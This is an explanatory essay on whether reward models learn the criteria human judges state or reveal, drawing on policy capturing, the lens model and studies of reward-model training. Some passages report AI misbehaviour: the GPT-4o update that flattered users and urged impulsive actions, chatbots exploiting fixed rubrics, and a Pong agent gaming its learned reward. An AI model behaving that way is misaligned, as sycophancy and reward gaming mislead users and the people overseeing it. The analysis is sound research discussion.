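# Can learned reward models recover the criteria human judges actually use?

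## How judges' criteria are measured and how reward models are trained

A reward model is a statistical model that scores an AI system's responses. Developers train it on human judgments. People read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and the model learns to give that answer the higher score. The developers then use the scores to train the AI system itself, so whatever the reward model has learned from the judgments affects the system's behaviour.

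A judge is a person who rates or compares cases, such as patients, job applicants or chatbot answers. A cue is any feature of a case that a judge could use, such as a patient's age or the length of an answer. Stated weights are how important the judge says each cue is. Revealed weights are how much each cue influenced the judge's decisions, as estimated from the judgments themselves. Psychologists have compared the two since the 1950s and have often found that experts misreport their own weights.

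Given that finding, a reward model could learn one of three things. Revealed weights are the obvious candidate because the training data consist of judgments. But if judges mostly apply the criteria they profess, and their lapses are random enough to cancel out over many judgments, the model may learn the stated weights instead. It may also learn neither, if some other feature of the responses happens to predict the judges' choices just as well.

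### Capturing a policy

Policy capturing is the standard way to estimate revealed weights. A researcher shows one judge many cases, records the judgments, and fits an equation that predicts them from the cues. The name comes from personnel research at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas around 1960. The researchers wanted to assign people to jobs in a way that maximised their total value to the US Air Force, but nobody could tell them how valuable each person would be in each job. Counsellors were already making such assignments by judgment. Joe Ward recalls in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* that he and his colleagues thought they might "capture" the counsellors' policy in a regression equation and use its predictions to fill in the missing values. Many writers call the same procedure judgment analysis, though some reserve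 that term for studies that also model what the judge is trying to estimate.

In an invented example, a supervisor sets pay rises using three facts about each employee: performance, current salary, and whether the employee has an offer from another firm. If each fact has two possible values, there are eight combinations. The researcher writes an employee profile for each combination and asks the supervisor what rise that employee should get.

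| Performance | Current salary | Outside offer | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| average | low | no | 1.5% |
| average | low | yes | 5.0% |
| average | high | no | 2.0% |
| average | high | yes | 3.5% |
| superior | low | no | 4.0% |
| superior | low | yes | 5.5% |
| superior | high | no | 2.5% |
| superior | high | yes | 6.0% |

Next the researcher codes superior performance, high salary and an outside offer as 1 and their opposites as 0, and regresses the rises on the three cues. Least squares gives:

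rise = 2.0 + 1.5 × performance − 0.5 × salary + 2.5 × offer

An outside offer adds 2.5 percentage points to the rise this supervisor gives, superior performance adds 1.5, and a high salary subtracts 0.5. As shares of their combined size, these weights are 56, 33 and 11 per cent. Cues on different scales, such as years and dollars, would need standardising before their weights could be compared this way. The equation accounts for about 90 per cent of the variance in the rises. The rest may reflect inconsistency by the supervisor or a rule that a simple sum cannot express.

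Real studies use more cases and choose the cues more carefully. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes a study in which 81 British judges made bail decisions by post on 41 hypothetical defendants. The researchers varied nine cues, chosen after reading the legal guidelines, interviewing judges and sitting in on hearings. Seven of the cases were duplicates, included to measure consistency, meaning whether a judge gave the same case the same decision. The researchers left another seven out of the fitting to test whether each captured policy could predict decisions it had not been fitted to. Dhami and Mumpower report that captured policies across the literature contain about three cues on average, usually fewer than the judge had available.

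A good fit does not show that judges add up weighted cues in their heads, because researchers have captured some policies equally well with rules that use only one cue. The weights are also harder to interpret when cues are correlated. The cues for the eight employees above were uncorrelated by construction, but in a real firm the superior performers probably earn more and attract more offers. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, list five statistical indices of a cue's importance, including the regression weight and the correlation between cue and judgment. The choice among these indices hardly matters when cues are uncorrelated, but they can contradict one another when cues are correlated, and John and Edwards knew of no evidence about which was psychologically right.

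### Asking judges for their weights

Stated weights seem easier to collect because researchers only have to ask judges for them, but there are many ways to ask. In the bail study, judges ranked the cues. Ranks then have to be converted into weights, and the choice of formula is somewhat arbitrary. With three cues, one common formula gives the first, second and third 50, 33 and 17 per cent, and another gives them 55, 27 and 18. A judge can instead divide 100 points among the cues, which avoids the conversion. John and Edwards suspected that this draws attention to the differences between weights rather than their ratios, which are what matter, but nobody had tested this. In a method Edwards developed, the judge gives the least important cue a 10 and scales the others against it, so that a cue twice as important gets a 20. Other researchers present the cues in pairs and ask which matters more.

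The simplest method, and the one used for AI responses, is to have people rate the importance of each cue separately. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) draws on PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the answers. Before talking to any model, participants rated the importance of eight attributes on scales from 0 to 100, for instance that a model "produces factual and informative responses". These ratings do not force a trade-off, so a participant can call everything important. After talking to the models, participants also said how much each of seven attributes had mattered in choosing the answer they had rated highest in reply to their first message. These are also stated weights, but they concern one remembered choice and could differ from the person's general priorities.

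Self-insight is how closely a judge's stated weights match the revealed ones. Suppose the supervisor divides 100 points as 70 for performance, 20 for salary and 10 for outside offers. If the revealed weights are 33, 11 and 56, the supervisor has poor self-insight by any measure. In less clear cases, the result depends on the measure. Many studies have used the correlation between the two sets of weights, but John and Edwards show that it can be badly misleading. The weights of a judge who relies almost entirely on the first of two cues can correlate perfectly with those of a judge who weighs the cues almost equally.

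They preferred to compare what the two sets of weights predict. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, report such a comparison from a study of faculty pay at Bowling Green State University. Faculty volunteers assigned salaries to 175 profiles built from 28 variables, and 40 of them also gave subjective weights. For all 40, the captured weights predicted salary assignments outside the fitting sample better than the subjective weights did. Because these cases were held out, the captured weights' advantage can't be explained by their fitting noise in the judgments used to estimate them.

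Edwards looked at predictions on the grounds that two rules that give the same evaluations are, for practical purposes, the same rule. This is sensible as long as future cases resemble past ones. It applies less well to reward models, because training on their scores changes the responses they later have to score.

### The lens model

In the pay example, no particular rise is correct. Judgments often do have a correct answer, and then researchers can ask how accurate the judge is as well as what the judge weighs. The framework for studying both is the lens model of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, although Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the original idea to his colleague Fritz Heider. A person who cannot observe something directly, such as the distance of an object or tomorrow's weather, has to infer it from cues that are each somewhat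 unreliable. The cues stand between the person and the object like a lens. A researcher can fit one regression relating the cues to the truth and another relating them to the judgment.

Kenneth Hammond, Brunswik's student, extended the lens model from perception to clinical judgment in 1955. He analysed a study in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47, almost as high as the 0.48 reached by the best linear combination of the four factors. Hammond also fitted an equation to each clinician's estimates for half the patients and used it to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other half. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85, so the clinicians' estimates were far more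 predictable than the patients' IQs.

In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues put the whole scheme into one formula, which Ledyard Tucker simplified the same year into the lens model equation:

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ, achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- Rₑ is the multiple correlation between the cues and the truth. It measures how predictable the environment is.
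- Rₛ is the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgments. It measures consistency in a second sense, how closely the judge sticks to one linear rule across cases.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, and so measures how well the judge's rule matches the one that holds in the environment.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the judge makes good use of patterns or cues that the linear equations miss.

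Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, G was 0.81, Rₑ 0.79, Rₛ 0.80 and C 0.05. With those averages, the first term of the equation is about 0.51 and the second about 0.02, so nearly all of the achievement comes from the linear part. They report an average achievement of 0.55, which need not match the sum of these terms because an average of products can differ from the product of the averages. They also estimated that predictions from each judge's own equation would correlate 0.64 with the truth, better than the judges' own judgments, because the equation applies the judge's weights consistently.

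Most questions about which chatbot answer is better have no objective truth to compare judgments with, but the lens model equation can still be used. Doherty and his co-authors note that a second judge can replace the truth, in which case rₐ measures agreement between the judges and is roughly G multiplied by both judges' Rₛ values. The second judge could be a reward model. Imperfect agreement between a reward model and a person could then mean that the two weigh cues differently (a low G), or only that the person is inconsistent (a low Rₛ). The percentage of the person's choices that the reward model predicts correctly does not distinguish between these explanations. G can also be high even though the weights differ, if the cues are strongly correlated.

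### Training on comparisons

Chatbot developers usually start with a language model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on example answers written by people. Such examples are of limited help with qualities like tone and creativity, which have no single correct form, and most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers collect preference data, records of which response a judge preferred.

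Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a current source. The second answer is marked as preferred. It was more accurate, but it was also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences, and the record doesn't show which of these differences led to the choice.

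The usual bridge from such records to scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 per cent chance. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability the formula assigns to the preferences the judges expressed. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer, which produces words, has been replaced with one that produces a single number. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to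 every response's score would leave the probabilities unchanged. This is one of several limits on what comparisons can determine.

Judges often rate how much better one response is than another, on a scale of perhaps five or eight points. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods that almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. Lambert also describes the instructions that companies write for their judges. Those for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, give pages of guidance on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Stated criteria in AI training can therefore come from the judge or the judge's employer, and outsiders mostly cannot check whether a finished model reflects either.

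*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes other approaches, including reward models that write out a verdict in words, methods that train the chatbot on preferences with no separate reward model, and preference data labeled by an AI system. The scoring model trained on human comparisons resembles policy capturing more closely than these do.

### Named and unnamed cues

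If the last layer of a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of features that the rest of the network extracts from the response, the difference between two scores is the weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula then amounts, as Liu and colleagues point out, to a logistic regression on those differences. A researcher could use the same regression to capture the pay-setting supervisor's policy by showing the supervisor two employees at a time and asking which deserved the larger rise.

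Policy capturing and reward models use different kinds of features. In policy capturing, the researcher names the cues before collecting any judgments, so each weight belongs to something like performance or community ties. A reward model's features are the internal numbers of a language model (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3). Nobody chose these features to stand for accuracy or politeness, and training normally changes them along with the weights, so the weights have no labels. A reward model also usually has one set of weights for many judges, whereas policy capturing fits each judge separately.

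A researcher who names cues in advance may leave out something the judge used. Hammond's clinicians did better, with a median correlation of 0.64, when they could also read what the patients had said about the inkblots, and no equation in the four factors could have explained the gain. Karelaia and Hogarth found the same sign of missing cues on a larger scale. C averaged 0.03 when the experimenter gave judges the value of every cue, and 0.13 when judges had to work the cues out for themselves, as people must when they read a chatbot's answer. A reward model takes the whole text as input, so it could pick up a cue that no researcher had listed, but its parameters would not identify that cue.

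To find out what a reward model weighs, a researcher therefore has to capture its policy too, by giving it responses that vary in named cues and regressing its scores on them. This is easier in one respect than capturing a person's policy, because a fixed scoring model gives the same response the same score every time, so the researcher doesn't need duplicates.

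## The view that reward models learn the weights judges reveal

People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to say why. If their stated criteria leave out part of what they value, only their choices can reveal it. On this view, a reward model trained on enough of those choices will learn how much weight the judges gave each cue, including cues no judge would have listed.

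### Recognising without describing

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the usual source for this argument. The researchers wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise success but can't necessarily demonstrate it or write a formula that rewards it. In one task, a simulated robot called Hopper had to learn to do a backflip. The researchers watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of the robot and marked the clip they preferred. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot trained on the model's scores. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

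Someone who can't write a formula for a backflip may still be able to say what they like about one. In most of the other experiments, the judges were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, so some of what the reward model learned may have been a criterion the judges had been given. For a simulated robot called Ant, the researchers asked for clips in which it was "standing upright", and human comparisons then worked better than comparisons generated from the task's official score.

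Results from the driving game Enduro are better evidence for the view. An agent that starts by acting at random seldom overtakes another car, so the game's points give it little to learn from. The human judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and an agent trained on their comparisons outscored one trained on the points. The reward model had learned something from the judges' choices that the points lacked.

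Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave more consistent comparisons than numerical scores. They still expected mistakes, and assumed that judges answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This changes the Bradley-Terry formula to

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

With this adjustment, the predicted probability that a judge prefers a given clip stays between 5 and 95 per cent, however large the difference in scores. Suppose one clip scores ten points higher than another and a tired judge picks the worse one. The ordinary formula gives that choice a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so training would pull the two scores together to make the choice more probable. The adjusted formula gives it a probability of about 1 in 20, so the mistake affects the scores much less. The reward model can then keep the judges' general rule without distorting it to fit their mistakes.

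### Models that predict better than their judges

Psychologists had found decades earlier that an equation capturing a judge's rule without the judge's lapses often predicted more accurately than the judge. Researchers who study judgment call replacing the judge with such an equation "bootstrapping", a term unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name.

The best-known demonstration is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using the patient's 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The patients' actual diagnoses were known, but Goldberg did not use them when he regressed each clinician's ratings on the scores. The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical equation's predictions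 correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 equations predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician whose ratings they were fitted to. Clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores. If so, they should have had an advantage over a weighted sum.

Goldberg also tested the equations on new patients. Equations fitted to half the profiles and tested on the other half still won 86 per cent of comparisons. Those fitted to only a tenth won 72 per cent.

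Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), describes a 1971 study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. In 1969 the psychology faculty rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes compared these ratings with the students' Graduate Record Examination scores, their undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of their previous colleges, all taken from their applications. The admissions committee's average rating correlated 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, while a model of the committee's judgments correlated 0.25. The committee's correlation was calculated from only 23 students because its rating scale changed slightly from year to year.

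Dawes set these two studies beside three others:

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Judges' average correlation with the outcome | Average for models of the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 29 clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 80 Illinois graduate students | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 41 Oregon graduate students | 0.37 | 0.43 |
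| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | laboratory participants | 0.84 | 0.89 |

In the ellipse experiment, the researchers computed the true values by multiplying pairs of cues and adding the products. A weighted sum of the cues has a different form, but one that imitated people's judgments still estimated the true values better than those people did.

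Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and the models of the officers classified 72 per cent correctly. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling the ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and 72 per cent of the models beat their officers. Whether bootstrapping succeeds can evidently depend on how the researcher codes the cues.

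### Why consistency helps

The lens model equation explains the gain. A captured policy is perfectly consistent, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the second term vanishes. The correlation between the model's predictions and the truth is then

rₘ = G Rₑ

Subtracting the judge's own achievement gives the model's advantage:

rₘ − rₐ = G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ) − C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the accuracy the judge loses through inconsistency. The second is the accuracy the model loses by ignoring any valid patterns or cues that the linear equation leaves out. For Goldberg's typical clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The first term is about 0.072 and the second about 0.045, so the model should be more accurate than the clinician by 0.027. Goldberg reports an average advantage of 0.028.

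Karelaia and Hogarth found a larger average advantage, 0.09, in a 2007 draft of their meta-analysis, which covers almost 320,000 judgments. The version they published in 2008 uses a revised set of 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the draft, the models outperformed the judges on average in every category of task and judge. The advantage was larger when the experimenter supplied the cue values, when the cues overlapped less, and when the judges were less expert. However, Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy as G multiplied by Rₑ rather than testing the models on new cases, which they acknowledge is the only real test.

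Dawes had explained bootstrapping in much the same way in 1971. A judge may apply valid principles poorly because of headaches, boredom or an unusually strong previous applicant, and the equation picks out the principles. Dawes added the condition that the judge's departures from the principles must not be systematically related to the cues. This condition matters for reward models. If judges skim when they are tired and favour whichever answer looks longer, their lapses are related to length, and any model fitted to their choices will give length some weight.

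A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) withdrew the explanation, writing "I was wrong". Linear models whose weights were random except for having the correct sign had predicted the outcomes about as well on average as models of the judges, and equal weights had done better still. Similarly, in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) found that random weights reliably beat expert assessors in three sets of hiring data covering 847 candidates, as long as every candidate got the same weights. A bootstrapped model may therefore beat its judge only because it is more consistent. The result is good evidence that fitting a model removes inconsistency, but little evidence about whether the model has the judge's particular weights.

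### From clinicians to reward models

Goldberg also has some evidence on pooling judges, as reward models usually do. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical clinician or the typical model. A model of these averaged ratings correlated only 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency, raising Rₛ from 0.77 to 0.89, so the model had less to gain, and it still lost whatever the clinicians had picked up beyond the weighted sum. If different judges label different pairs, fitting one reward model to all their choices does some of this averaging, and pooling may help more than modelling any one judge.

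Pooling also makes judgments easier to predict. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 16 insurance managers evaluated 200 job candidates, each described by 66 cues. Each manager's equation predicted that manager's judgments on held-out cases with a correlation between 0.45 and 0.70. For the managers' averaged judgments, the correlation was 0.74.

But the pooled weights may not match those of any individual judge. Suppose half the judges prefer long answers and the other half prefer short ones equally strongly. A model fitted to all their choices will give length a weight near zero, although every judge cares about it. Doherty and his co-authors object to treating such disagreement as noise, because it often reflects honest differences of opinion. A defender of the revealed-weights view can answer that a reward model learns the weights of the group, which is what a developer with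 one chatbot and many users needs. That answer is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the one bootstrapping supports, which is about individual judges.

Reward models also have far more parameters than the equations fitted to clinicians' judgements, so they could fit the judges' errors along with their rule. An equation with 11 weights fitted to hundreds of cases cannot reproduce a clinician's occasional errors, but it can fit more of them when cases are scarce. In the hospital sample where Goldberg's clinicians did best, equations fitted to 66 patients beat 28 of the 29 clinicians on the remaining patients, while equations fitted to 33 patients beat only 62 per cent of them. Developers can limit how much a reward model fits these errors. Christiano and his co-authors set aside about 37 per cent of the comparisons to check each of several reward models, penalised large parameters to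 keep the error on those comparisons close to the training error, and averaged the models' scores.

The same flexibility could be an advantage. With the meta-analysis's average values for G, Rₑ and Rₛ, C would have to exceed about 0.35 for judges to do better than their linear models, and it was only 0.13 for judges who worked out the cues themselves. But even a C of 0.13 suggests that a linear equation leaves out something valid, and a reward model might keep some of it because it can represent interactions between cues. Researchers have also found that labels produced by reward models are easier to describe than raw human labels, as one would expect if training removed some of the inconsistency.

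The lack of a known outcome is a harder problem. Goldberg intended bootstrapping for this situation. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges callers' risk and seldom learns what happened to them. He reasoned that if models beat judges wherever the outcome is known, they probably do so where it isn't. The inference is plausible when the two kinds of task are similar, and perhaps for chatbot answers that contain checkable facts, but it is much weaker for tone or tact.

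Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 comment on a proposal by Joe Ward and a colleague to assign people to jobs by a captured policy. Cronbach and Gleser thought this would reduce errors due to fluctuating attention and, if several judges contributed, to personal quirks. But if the judges shared a misconception about some piece of information, the captured policy would contain it too. This supports the view as a description of what reward models learn, since a misplaced weight is still one the judges revealed. It is also a reason not to assume that the result will be better than the judges, and without an outcome to check against, nobody can measure how much worse it is.

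### Accuracy on held-out judgments

Defenders can reply that a reward model only has to predict what people prefer, not an outcome, so it should be tested on choices left out of its training. If it predicts those, it must have learned something general about how the judges choose, whether or not anyone can name the cues. Policy-capturing models have predicted such choices many times. In the Bowling Green pay study, captured weights predicted them better than stated weights did, which supports learning from choices over learning from statements. The problem of random weights doesn't affect this result, because the studies that raised it measured how well weights predicted outcomes, while the pay study measured how well they predicted the judges' own choices.

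High accuracy on held-out choices would show that a reward model had not merely memorised its training data. Moderate accuracy would be harder to interpret. If judges choose at random a tenth of the time, even a model with exactly their weights can't be right about more than 95 per cent of their choices on average, and it will do worse if many of the pairs are close. Showing judges some pairs twice would help measure how much of the shortfall is due to their inconsistency.

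A model can also predict well with the wrong weights. Dawes points out that if two cues are uncorrelated, a rule that counts the second twice as much as the first correlates 0.80 with a rule that does the reverse. If the cues are also normally distributed, the two rules agree on which of two cases is better about 80 per cent of the time. A reward model with the weights reversed could therefore look much like a correct model of a somewhat inconsistent judge. When the cues are positively correlated, as accuracy and length might be in a set of chatbot answers, the two rules agree even more often.

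The test is also limited because held-out choices usually come from the same collection of responses as the training choices. Christiano and colleagues tried training reward models only on comparisons collected at the start, before the agents had learned much. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it rallied endlessly. A program made the comparisons in this experiment from the game's true score, so human inconsistency can't have been the cause. The reward model had not learned everything that mattered later from the early clips. Christiano and colleagues concluded that developers should keep collecting comparisons while the agent trains, so that judges see its new behaviour before it differs too much from what the reward model learned to score.

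## The view that judges' stated criteria are the right thing to learn

On this view, a reward model should learn the criteria that people are prepared to defend. People comparing chatbot answers may favour the longer answer, or the one that flatters them, and many would say afterwards that neither length nor flattery should count. A model that learned exactly how judges weigh different criteria would learn these preferences too. The view concerns what a model ought to learn, so showing that choices predict other choices doesn't refute it.

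Another advantage of stated criteria is that people can read them and object. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four chatbot answers to each of up to 20 contentious prompts. Participants then rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include "relevant Islamic context". If people who disagree like this only rank answers, their preferences may cancel out in the reward model without anyone knowing that they disagreed.

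### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blames a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

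Before launch, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Most of OpenAI's automated tests also gave good results, but none of them tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

This is an example of revealed preferences leading a developer to a result it did not want. OpenAI could call the result a fault, and not just a popular style, because its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it would refine its training to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy, a kind of correction that requires naming the fault first.

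The example supports stated criteria less clearly than their defenders might like. The criterion was OpenAI's, and in its account the company doesn't mention asking users who pressed thumbs-up whether they would take back their choice. The written principle also didn't prevent the launch. The testers who gave the warning could tell that something was wrong without quite saying what, an ability that defenders of revealed weights emphasise. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the thumbs data may not have been the main cause.

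### How stated criteria enter training

The oldest way to teach a reward model stated criteria is to give its judges labelling guidelines, such as the ones OpenAI wrote for InstructGPT. The model still learns from the judges' choices, so it can learn the criteria only to the extent that the judges follow them.

A developer can also skip the human judges and give the criteria to a language model, usually called a language-model judge, which scores the responses. The criteria may be a rubric written for one prompt or general principles like those in the Model Spec. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) note that training on rubric scores has brought consistent gains. They also note that a chatbot can learn to exploit a fixed rubric, and that qualities nobody listed can start to matter as training changes its answers. Their method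 revises the criteria during training.

Another approach is to ask people about individual features as well as whole responses. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* with pictures of mushrooms that varied in six features, such as colour and smell. Participants said which of two mushrooms was better, which value of each feature was better, and which features had mattered. The method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It then creates new comparisons by swapping the two mushrooms' values on the unmentioned features and keeping the preference the same.

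The method could remove an influence on chatbot training that a judge would disown. Suppose a judge prefers a long, accurate answer to a short, inaccurate one and says that accuracy decided it. The method would add a comparison between a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one, and record the accurate answer as preferred. A reward model trained on both comparisons is less likely to reward length. If length did sway the judge, the added comparison may misreport what the judge would have chosen, but on this view that is an improvement. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such swaps may be hard to make in text.

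In a study of 36 people, reward models trained on fuller answers became accurate with fewer comparisons than those trained on choices alone, especially when few features mattered. However, the researchers had given participants a scoring rule and trained them to use it. The study therefore shows that people can convey a rule they have been given, which is easier than describing their own.

The last approach is to train the reward model on people's reasons. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated robot crossing rough ground. In 350 comparisons of routes, a person marked the better route and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons from the same internal features, so the reasons could influence what those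 features represented. Robots trained with the model's scores added to the ordinary task reward reached the goal 77.5 per cent of the time, against 67.5 per cent with the task reward alone. That comparison shows the value of human feedback in general but doesn't isolate the contribution of the reasons.

### Training on critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique of two responses before giving a verdict. Developers usually train such models by rewarding them whenever the verdict matches the human preference. With only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right for a bad reason. In one example, a model and a human critic both chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution, the model because it was well structured and the human because the other answer contained historical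 errors.

Wang and colleagues used another language model to compare each critique with the human one, and counted the critique as flawed if the two didn't match closely enough. By this measure, 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 per cent of those from a small model trained as a reward model.

Their training method works as follows:

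1. The reward model reads a prompt and two responses, and writes several critiques, each ending in a verdict.
2. A second language model picks out the core points in each critique and in the human one, ignoring minor complaints, and measures their overlap with an F1 score. This score is high only if the model makes most of the human's points and adds few others.
3. A critique with an invalid format earns −1 and one with the wrong verdict earns 0. One with the right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 (the researchers fix the size) if the overlap is above 0.5.
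4. Training makes the critiques that earned more than the average for that pair more likely, and the others less likely. If every verdict is right, the bonus is all that distinguishes them.
5. Most preference data include no human critiques, so a further model learns to predict the reward from the examples that have them and supplies the bonus for the rest. The researchers keep updating it because its predictions get worse as the reward model's critiques change.

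The results are positive but modest. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the critique bonus. The bonus improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. They report averages of 64.8 per cent with the bonus and 61.6 without, although the seven scores they list for the version with the bonus average 63.4. They then used each version to train a chatbot, and four language models compared the two chatbots' answers. On average, they preferred the chatbot trained using the version with the bonus 52 per cent of the time and the other 39 per cent, with the rest ties. The preferred chatbot wrote shorter answers, so a bias towards longer answers doesn't explain the result.

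The reasons people give therefore seem to contain useful information that their choices lack. But these tests measure accuracy, and a reward model could become more accurate without giving each criterion the weight it has in the human critiques. It could also learn to write the critique a person would write while basing its verdict on something else.

### Whether language models follow a rubric

The main objection to this view is that a language model may not apply the criteria it is given. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgeProfile* with a form of policy capturing. They asked 21 language models to compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on each of 87 cues, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. They then estimated each model's revealed weights by logistic regression of its overall verdicts on its own cue comparisons.

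For the rubric test, they fitted a second set of weights that best predicted the preferences recorded in each dataset, some from people and some from AI systems or benchmark answers. These were the target. They wrote the six most heavily weighted cues into a rubric, gave it to a model, and estimated the model's weights again from its new verdicts. Their measure of alignment is the cosine similarity between the model's weights w and the target weights t:

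alignment = 100 × (w · t) / (|w| |t|)

The alignment score is 100 when the two sets of weights are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike the correlation that John and Edwards criticised, it distinguishes weights of 0.90 and 0.10 from weights of 0.55 and 0.45, giving the two sets a score of 84.

| Model | Accuracy without rubric | Accuracy with rubric | Alignment without rubric | Alignment with rubric | Alignment of an equation using only the six cues |
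|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 58.9 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 60.5 | 74.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 51.2 | 71.5 | 57.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 69.9 | 71.9 | 59.9 |

With the rubric, the weights of three of the four models moved towards the target, two of them by a long way. The smallest model's weights moved away from it, even though that model agreed with the recorded preferences more often than it did without the rubric.

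The target has weights for all 87 cues, so an equation that used the six named cues as well as possible would score only 57 to 60 (last column). A model can therefore score well below 100 without ignoring its rubric. The rubric also listed the cues without weights, and the target came from recorded preferences rather than anyone's stated weights. The test therefore gives only indirect evidence about whether a model would follow stated weights.

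People can also agree on criteria but weigh them differently. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. In one response, the assistant says it has no concept of response time and offers instructions for setting an alarm. In the other, it simply agrees to remind the user. Seven people all agreed that the first response was more open about its limitations and the second more direct, but they split three to four on which was better. A rubric that listed both qualities without ranking them would not have resolved the disagreement.

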